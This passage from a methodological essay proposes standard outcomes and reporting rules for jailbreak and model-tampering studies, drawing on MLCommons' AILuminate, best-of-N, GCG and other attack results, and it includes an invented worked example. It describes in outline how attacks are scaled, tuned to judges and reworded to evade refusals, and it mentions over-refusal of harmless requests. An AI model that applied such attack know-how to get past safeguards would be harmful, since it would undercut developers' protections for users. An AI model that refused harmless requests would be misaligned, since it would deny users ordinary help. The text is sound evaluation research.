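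MLCommons describes version 1.0 as a "design study", a first run meant to show how much each part of the process contributes to the variation in the results. The idea comes from generalizability theory, a method for studying the reliability of test scores. Suppose a category has *n* requests and a model answers each one *m* times. In a simple version, the variance of the measured rate is:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{requests}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}}}{nm}$$

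The first term comes from differences between requests, and the second from differences between responses to the same request. Suppose both variances are 0.05. With 24 requests and one response to each, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points. Collecting ten responses per request reduces it to 4.8 points, while using 48 requests with one response each reduces it to 4.6 points and takes 48 responses instead of 240. If a first run gave similar estimates, writing more requests would be better than repeating the old ones.

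MLCommons has not published such estimates for version 1.0, or margins of error for its rates. Without them, nobody can weight its results properly in a meta-analysis. MLCommons identifies the 24 baseline requests per category as the smallest sample in the process. For a single model, one request out of 24 changes the baseline by 4.2 percentage points, and a model with no violations in those 24 requests could still have a true violation rate as high as 14%, the upper limit of a 95% interval.

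### Withheld prompts

MLCommons does not disclose the attacks it used, the resulting prompts, the code, or the models and instructions that make up the evaluator. It also withholds each model's results by hazard and by type of attack. Publishing the prompts could help people misuse models and let developers train their models on those prompts. A public evaluator would let developers tune their models to it. MLCommons treats each disclosure as irreversible and weighs the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one.

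MLCommons is withholding the results by hazard partly for a statistical reason. It has decided to publish such sensitive figures for individual models only with margins of error, and it can't yet calculate margins that account for the evaluator's mistakes. It expects to publish individual models' figures for child sexual exploitation later, because child-safety experts told it that they would be useful. For weapons capable of mass harm, it expects to keep publishing only averages across models.

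Openness also has benefits. For *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful tasks from AILuminate in various literary and scholarly styles to test whether models still refused. They could do this only because MLCommons had not kept all the tasks private. The newsletter *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) calls for evaluators to release results for individual test items in as much detail as possible.

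*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators document their methods and uncertainty but withhold details that could enable misuse or undermine the test.

Other organisations also keep their requests private. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance of breaking a model's safeguards in one attempt, which at least makes the number of attempts clear. Its figures for Gemini 4 Neon are 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. But a reviewer can't tell whether Gray Swan's requests are harder or easier than MLCommons', or whether any appear in both tests.

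MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing unofficial results from AILuminate tests, so researchers who ran the public requests themselves might have data to pool but not be allowed to publish it as AILuminate results.

MLCommons could release more data without releasing the prompts by publishing a table of verdicts that identifies requests and attacks only by code number. Outsiders could then estimate the variation between requests and calculate how often at least one attack succeeded. The table would still reveal which models are weakest in which categories unless MLCommons left out the most sensitive categories, and it couldn't be linked to other studies without some shared requests.

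Alternatively, approved researchers could analyse the full records privately and publish only the pooled results. MLCommons keeps these records for authorised auditors and researchers, and says that a member organisation has already reviewed the attack implementations.

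## What the cases imply for a core outcome set

MLCommons changed so much between versions 0.5 and 1.0 that nobody can tell what caused its results to change. In most of the other cases, one choice accounts for much of the difference. Researchers could prevent some of these differences by agreeing on a common choice before they run their studies, and a reviewer could correct for others by adjusting published results.

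| Case | What varied | How far the result moved | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation Exploitation and GCG | Best of 392 responses, or a single one | 89% against 31%, with an unknown share due to the extra attempts | Agreement; the published figures don't allow a correction |
| Best-of-N on Llama-3.1-8B | 5 or 100 target calls | 43.5% to 96%, enough to overtake TAP | Agreement, or correction if papers publish the whole curve |
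| Maple and colleagues' tests of bijection learning on Mistral-7B | Average, best or union of 36 configurations | 15.9%, 81% or 100% | Correction, if papers publish every configuration |
| Nguyen and colleagues' translation attack | The judge and its definition of success | 96.0% to 2.7% | Agreement, or rescoring of saved responses |
| *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* | Automated judge or human labels | 54.9% to 29.7% | Correction, with a representative labelled sample |
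| Political requests that Chouldechova and colleagues checked | Whether the requests were really harmful | A baseline of 86%, with one clear violation in ten requests | Agreement on better requests; no correction can supply them |
| Beyer and colleagues' runs of GCG | Formatting, precision and system prompt | 47% to 85% | Agreement on settings and code |
| The TAR defence | Order of the training examples, over five runs | Two attacks went from complete failure to over 60% accuracy | Agreement on the number of runs, though a new attack could still break it |
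| MLCommons version 1.0 | Correction with error rates from an unrepresentative sample | 18.65% to an impossible −42% | Neither, until someone labels a representative sample |
| Hagendorff and colleagues' nine targets | The target model | 2.86% to 90% | Neither, because the models really differ |

Agreeing on standards would help in more of these cases than correcting results would. Most corrections also need data that papers rarely publish, such as the number of successes at each attempt or labels for responses that the judge rejected, so researchers would have to agree to publish that data. A core outcome set for attack studies therefore needs to specify the minimum data to report as well as the outcomes to measure.

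### A draft set

No core outcome set for attack studies appears to exist. The one below is an original proposal based on these cases. It follows COMET's order of scope, outcomes and instruments. Nobody has put it through a Delphi survey or a vote, so it is a starting point for a consensus process.

The set covers studies that attack text-based language models and report a success rate. It has one version for jailbreaks and one for tampering, which share most of their outcomes. It excludes attacks on tool-using agents, where success often means an action rather than an answer. It also excludes prompt injection, where the user may be the victim.

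| Outcome | Jailbreak studies | Tampering studies |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Always | Always |
| Usefulness of the answer | Always | Always |
| Baseline rate | Unaltered requests, with as many attempts as the attack | The same requests on the untouched model |
| Attempts and cost | Target calls per request | Training steps, examples, runs and settings tried |
| Capability kept | If a defence alters the model | Always, for the original, defended and tampered models |
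| Refusal of harmless requests | If the study tests a defence | If the study tests a defence |

Compliance and usefulness are separate outcomes because an attack can get past a refusal and still produce a poor answer. The number of attempts and the cost are strictly measurement conditions rather than outcomes, but they belong in the set because a success rate is very hard to interpret without them.

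A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so a study of a defence also has to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. Beyer and colleagues find that few defence papers measure this properly, and that many report only tests of general ability. The draft requires the refusal rate on harmless requests only in studies where it matters, just as the arthritis set requires X-rays only in trials where they matter.

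*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a shared format for evaluation results, included an item only if someone already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary, and others were likely to report it in future. The factual correctness of harmful answers would probably fail the last condition because checking it takes experts or costly searches, so the draft core outcome set leaves it optional.

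### Instruments and reporting

Under the StrongREJECT instructions, the judge's verdict on refusal could measure compliance, and its two ratings could give a rough measure of usefulness. An open-weight judge in a fixed version would be best, because a company can change a commercial one without notice. Where a safeguard is meant to remove knowledge, accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions would measure usefulness instead.

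Beyer and colleagues recommend scoring responses with more than one popular judge, since judging takes little compute compared with running attacks. They also recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for every new attack or defence. The sample should include responses that the judge scored as failures, or it will miss the judge's false negatives.

Jailbreak studies would report success after 1, 10 and 100 target calls, stopping earlier if their budget doesn't allow 100. They would use the sampling settings that ordinary users get. According to Beyer and colleagues, most studies use greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most likely next token, and this can make a model look safer than it is in use. Jailbreak studies would also let each response run to its natural end instead of cutting it off at a fixed length.

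For harmless requests, Beyer and colleagues suggest extending XSTest, a small set of innocent questions that sound alarming, such as how to pop a balloon by stabbing it. Another dataset, CoCoNot, has 1,306 similar examples. Asking for a sample phishing email in order to learn the warning signs is a less suitable request, because a developer could reasonably want its model to refuse. Each harmless request needs only one response, so even a small team can test a large sample.

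A named outcome and instrument still don't fully specify a number. In the four parts that Williamson and colleagues describe, one jailbreak outcome would be:

- **Domain:** compliance.
- **Instrument:** the StrongREJECT instructions, with a named version of an open-weight judge.
- **Result for each request:** whether any of the first ten responses complied.
- **Aggregation:** the share of requests that succeeded, with equal weight for each category of harm.

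The reporting minimum covers what a reviewer would need to recalculate the results. A paper would identify its requests, the target model's version and settings, and every attack configuration the team tried, including those that failed. For each request and configuration, a data file would give the number of attempts, the number of successes and the first attempt that succeeded. The paper would also describe the judge, report its true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives against human labels, and explain how the team chose the responses to label.

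### The set applied to an invented study

Suppose a team trains a defence into an open-weight model and tests it against one jailbreak. The team sends 200 harmful requests from a public list, draws ten responses to each, and scores them all with the same judge. It also sends 250 harmless requests once each. The figures are invented.

| Outcome | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
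| Compliance, one call | 40% | 14% |
| Compliance, one call, adjusted with human labels | 29% | 12% |
| Compliance, ten calls | 78% | 52% |
| Useful answer, one call | 25% | 9% |
| Baseline compliance, one call | 3% | 1% |
| Baseline compliance, ten calls | 12% | 4% |
| Exam accuracy, no attack | 60% | 58% |
| Harmless requests refused | 4% | 20% |

Without the defence, the judge counted 80 of the 200 first responses as compliant. The team labelled a random 50 of those and found that 35 really complied. It also labelled a random 50 of the 120 that the judge had rejected, and one of them complied. The adjusted rate is:

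$$\frac{80\times\frac{35}{50}+120\times\frac{1}{50}}{200}=\frac{56+2.4}{200}\approx 29\%$$

The 95% interval is about 22% to 36%. With the defence, the judge counted 28 responses as compliant. The team labelled all 28 and confirmed 21. They also labelled a random 50 of the 172 rejected responses and found one more that was compliant, which gives an estimated compliance rate of 12%.

The abstract could truthfully report that the defence cut the ASR from 40% to 14%. The full table shows that the fall is 17 points rather than 26 when measured with human labels, that more than half the requests still succeed within ten calls, and that the model now refuses one harmless question in five. A reviewer could compare the ten-call rates with those from another paper that used the same judge and requests. But the team labelled only first responses, so the ten-call rates still contain the judge's errors.

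In a tampering study, the team would report the amount of training instead of the number of calls. It might try 40 training settings, each for up to 500 steps, and publish the resulting compliance, usefulness and exam accuracy for each one.

### What existing proposals require

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, choose estimands that would support the claim they want to make, check that complying with each request would count as harm, and report the judge's performance for each model and attack. Two teams could do all of this and still produce results that can't be pooled, because one could define success as compliance on the first attempt and the other as a usable answer within 50 attempts. Readers would see the mismatch, but the teams would need a common outcome to remove it.

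Maple and colleagues want a new minimum standard for attacks with adjustable settings: the ASR of every configuration, the best and mean ASR, and their two measures of variation and coverage. They consider a mean meaningful only if the paper states how it weights the configurations. They cite an attack whose success against Claude 2 rose from 24% to 74% when its developers changed one setting. The attack's paper reported such variation openly, but its abstract gave only the best figure. This standard would fit within the reporting minimum, but it doesn't specify a judge, a set of requests or a number of attempts.

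*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) proposes simplifying the task itself by using narrow tests that need no judge. Schwinn also led the Coin Flip audit of automated judges. One test checks whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect. In another, developers would train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a certain hidden input. Success is then unambiguous, and researchers know in advance that a successful input exists.

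They would also test each type of harm separately. Some benchmarks combine copyright with other harms, but not every developer trains its models to avoid reproducing copyrighted text. A model that was never meant to refuse such requests then looks easy to attack. A core outcome set should therefore include results by category before any overall rate.

Results from the secret-key test would be easy to pool, but the test measures how well an attack searches, not whether a model will help with fraud. Schwinn and colleagues concede that simplified tests could widen the gap between research and real attacks. For example, people found that simple rewording could jailbreak most leading models, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. Simplified tests would therefore work best as an optional outcome for papers about attack algorithms.

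They also call for public leaderboards, open-weight targets and for reviewers to discourage attacks without open code. These changes would make experiments easier to repeat, but a leaderboard can also standardise an unsuitable measure.

Government guidance mostly concerns evaluations in general. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide of voluntary practices for choosing and running benchmarks and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for each test item as well as totals. The draft also describes releasing transcripts and measuring worst-case behaviour as emerging practices.

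The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they ran every task five times in their own study. They point out that a system that always fails the same tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails different tasks each time, although the first is much easier to fix. The same difference can be lost in an ASR but would be visible in the counts for each request.

Other guidance does not cover attacks. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The network's first guidance, completed in July 2026, excludes safeguard and red-team testing, including automated tests of refusals (NAAIMES, 2026).

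NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a draft method for organisations to design assessments around their own needs. This suits a company checking its own chatbot, but a reviewer would struggle to combine results from different organisations. A separate NIST draft (2026), open for comment until December 18, defines terms for attacks and countermeasures, with a focus on AI agents. These terms could help describe the scope of a future core outcome set.

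*Every Eval Ever* standardises how evaluations are recorded and lets researchers choose the test. Each record describes who ran the evaluation, which model they tested, the settings and the scores. An optional file holds the individual prompts and responses. The format has few required fields so that contributors can add old and incomplete results, and the database already covers 22,235 models.

A shared format is useful even where results conflict. The database holds two scores for the same LLaMA model on the same exam, 63.7 and 48.8, which differ because the testers used different software. Like "attack success rate", "perplexity" (a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better) can refer to more than one quantity. In another comparison, Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 5.5 or 8.8, depending on whether the software divides the same total by the number of tokens or the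 number of words.

The shared format in *Every Eval Ever* can't supply information that nobody recorded. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of records include the temperature and 27% include the service that ran the model. A core outcome set could complement the format by specifying which optional fields an attack study has to fill in, starting with the file of individual responses.

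Unlike the arthritis set, none of these proposals has a regulator's backing. Beyer and colleagues would rely on conferences to mandate guidelines for each subfield and on reviewers to reject papers that ignore them. Medicine has a precedent in CROWN, a group led by journal editors that promotes core outcome sets in women's health.

### Objections and replies

Security researchers could object that success rates measure the wrong thing. An attacker needs only one method that works, so a model's security depends on the best attack anyone can design for it. Schwinn and colleagues express this as a maximum:

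$$\delta^*(x)=\max_{\tilde{x}\,\in\,C(x)} d\left(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\right)$$

Here *f* is the model, *C*(*x*) is the set of altered versions of the prompt *x* that the attacker may use, and *d* measures how far the response to an altered prompt differs from the original response. Any attack that researchers run gives only a lower bound on *δ*\*, and averaging lower bounds does not produce the maximum. In earlier research on other kinds of models, researchers broke more than 50 defences that had appeared at leading conferences by tailoring attacks to them.

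The objection is right that a low ASR shows only that certain attacks failed within a certain budget, whereas a high one shows that the model is vulnerable. A core outcome set should not let developers present a low average as proof of security. Studies following the draft would report each attack separately, so readers could take the maximum themselves. The set is also only a minimum, so teams can add any tailored attacks they like.

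Studies of tailored attacks also need common outcomes. If one team counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success and another requires a usable plan, the "best" attack may be the one with the most lenient judge. Rates also show things that a maximum can't, such as whether a widely known attack that takes few resources still works, or how many more attempts an attacker needs because of a defence.

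Some red teaming is meant to find a failure nobody had thought to look for, rather than to produce a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe such work as an "existence proof." One convincing example may be enough for a developer to act on, and requiring tests of 200 requests would only delay the discovery. The core outcome set has to exclude this work explicitly, or reviewers may apply the set anyway and reject exploratory papers for lacking percentages. The set would apply once researchers turn an example into a claim about how often an attack works.

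Gaming is harder to prevent here than in arthritis trials, where patients can't reduce joint swelling by studying the protocol. Developers can train a model on the public requests, and attackers can tune their prompts to a known judge. If everyone used the same compromised test, a pooled result would look very precise but still be wrong. Beyer and colleagues found that a model trained on prompts from the same source as its test looked more robust than it was.

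A core set can reduce this risk by fixing the outcomes while the requests change. For example, compliance within ten calls can be defined the same way for a new list of requests, although that list may be easier or harder. Teams can also use one judge to guide an attack and a different one to score it. Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing each new dataset with a small public section for development and a full version for final claims, but they warn that researchers may start treating the small section as good enough. None of these measures would stop a determined developer from training on similar requests, so independent tests with private requests would still be necessary.

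Consensus may also take too long. Rheumatologists were drawing up lists of outcomes in 1980 but did not agree on a core set until the Maastricht conference in 1992. Language models change within months, and Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that research on simplified problems may become obsolete as models improve. A core set written in 2023 might have required keyword matching on single chatbot replies.

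The outcomes should last longer than the instruments. Whether the model complied, how many attempts it took and whether the answer was useful were sensible outcomes to measure for Llama 2, and they still are. *Every Eval Ever* drew on feedback from about 150 researchers and publishes its format in numbered versions, so new fields can be added without rewriting old records. The judge in a core outcome set for attacks could be updated in the same way, provided that researchers score some old responses with both versions. Attacks on agents may need new outcomes, which is one reason to leave these attacks out of the first version.

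Publishing successful prompts could help attackers as well as reviewers, because the prompts are working attacks. This is one reason MLCommons withholds its own. Under the draft, teams would report counts and settings, which they can usually publish without the prompts or responses. They would also report request identifiers, so that reviewers can allow for overlap. For the most dangerous topics, a trusted organisation may have to hold the records and publish only pooled results, which outsiders would be less able to check.

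A more basic problem is that nobody has a patient's standing to say which failures of a language model matter most. Patients could tell rheumatologists that fatigue mattered because they lived with the disease. The people who gave feedback on *Every Eval Ever* included benchmark creators, governance experts and industry practitioners, most of whom produce or use evaluations professionally. A Delphi survey of attack researchers alone could easily repeat the early rheumatologists' mistake.

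Several groups could share the role. Victims of fraud and harassment know which kinds of text do damage, and people who work with abused children know about harms that researchers should not try to reproduce. Ordinary users lose out when a model refuses a harmless question about medicine or the law. These groups would probably disagree about priorities, and potential victims of a weapons attack could be anywhere in the world. Their disagreement would still be more informative than a consensus among people who write similar papers.

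Beyer and colleagues also consider whether standardisation is worth the trouble. Image generation improved quickly even though critics had shown that its usual metrics were biased and disagreed with human perception. This suggests that researchers can invent better methods despite poor measurement, but a company that wants to know how much a defence reduces fraud still needs an accurate estimate of its effect.

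### Where the medical comparison fails

A reviewer who has the model's weights and the attack's code can rerun old experiments under one protocol, as He and colleagues did with 11 attacks. Where this is practical, it is usually better than trying to reconcile and pool the published rates. Rerunning is possible because a model, unlike a patient who has taken a drug, can be returned to the same state and sent the same request thousands of times, with or without an attack.

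Researchers can't always reproduce earlier results, even in studies without attacks. Batzner and colleagues repeated 14 public benchmarks on three models and compared the results for each question. They couldn't compare one benchmark because the software had selected different examples from the same dataset. In another, the official records for one model contained only empty answers. Companies also alter or withdraw commercial models, so Schwinn and colleagues propose that they give researchers access to fixed versions for guaranteed periods.

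Attackers and developers also respond to published results, which a disease like arthritis does not. After researchers showed in 2023 that attacks built on open-weight models also worked on commercial ones, some companies updated their models to resist those attacks. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the updated models were more robust in general or only blocked those particular attacks. Published defences also attract new attacks. A pooled estimate of a drug's effect may hold for decades, but a pooled estimate of a jailbreak's success applies only to a certain period, so every result needs a date and a model version.

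Studies in a medical meta-analysis differ partly for reasons that researchers can't fully control, such as how ill the patients are. In attack studies, researchers choose nearly everything, including the requests, the number of attempts, the temperature and the configurations. They could remove much of the heterogeneity by making the same choices. Until they do, part of the spread between papers will come from those choices, and a prediction interval for the next study would reflect differences in settings as much as differences in how vulnerable the models are.
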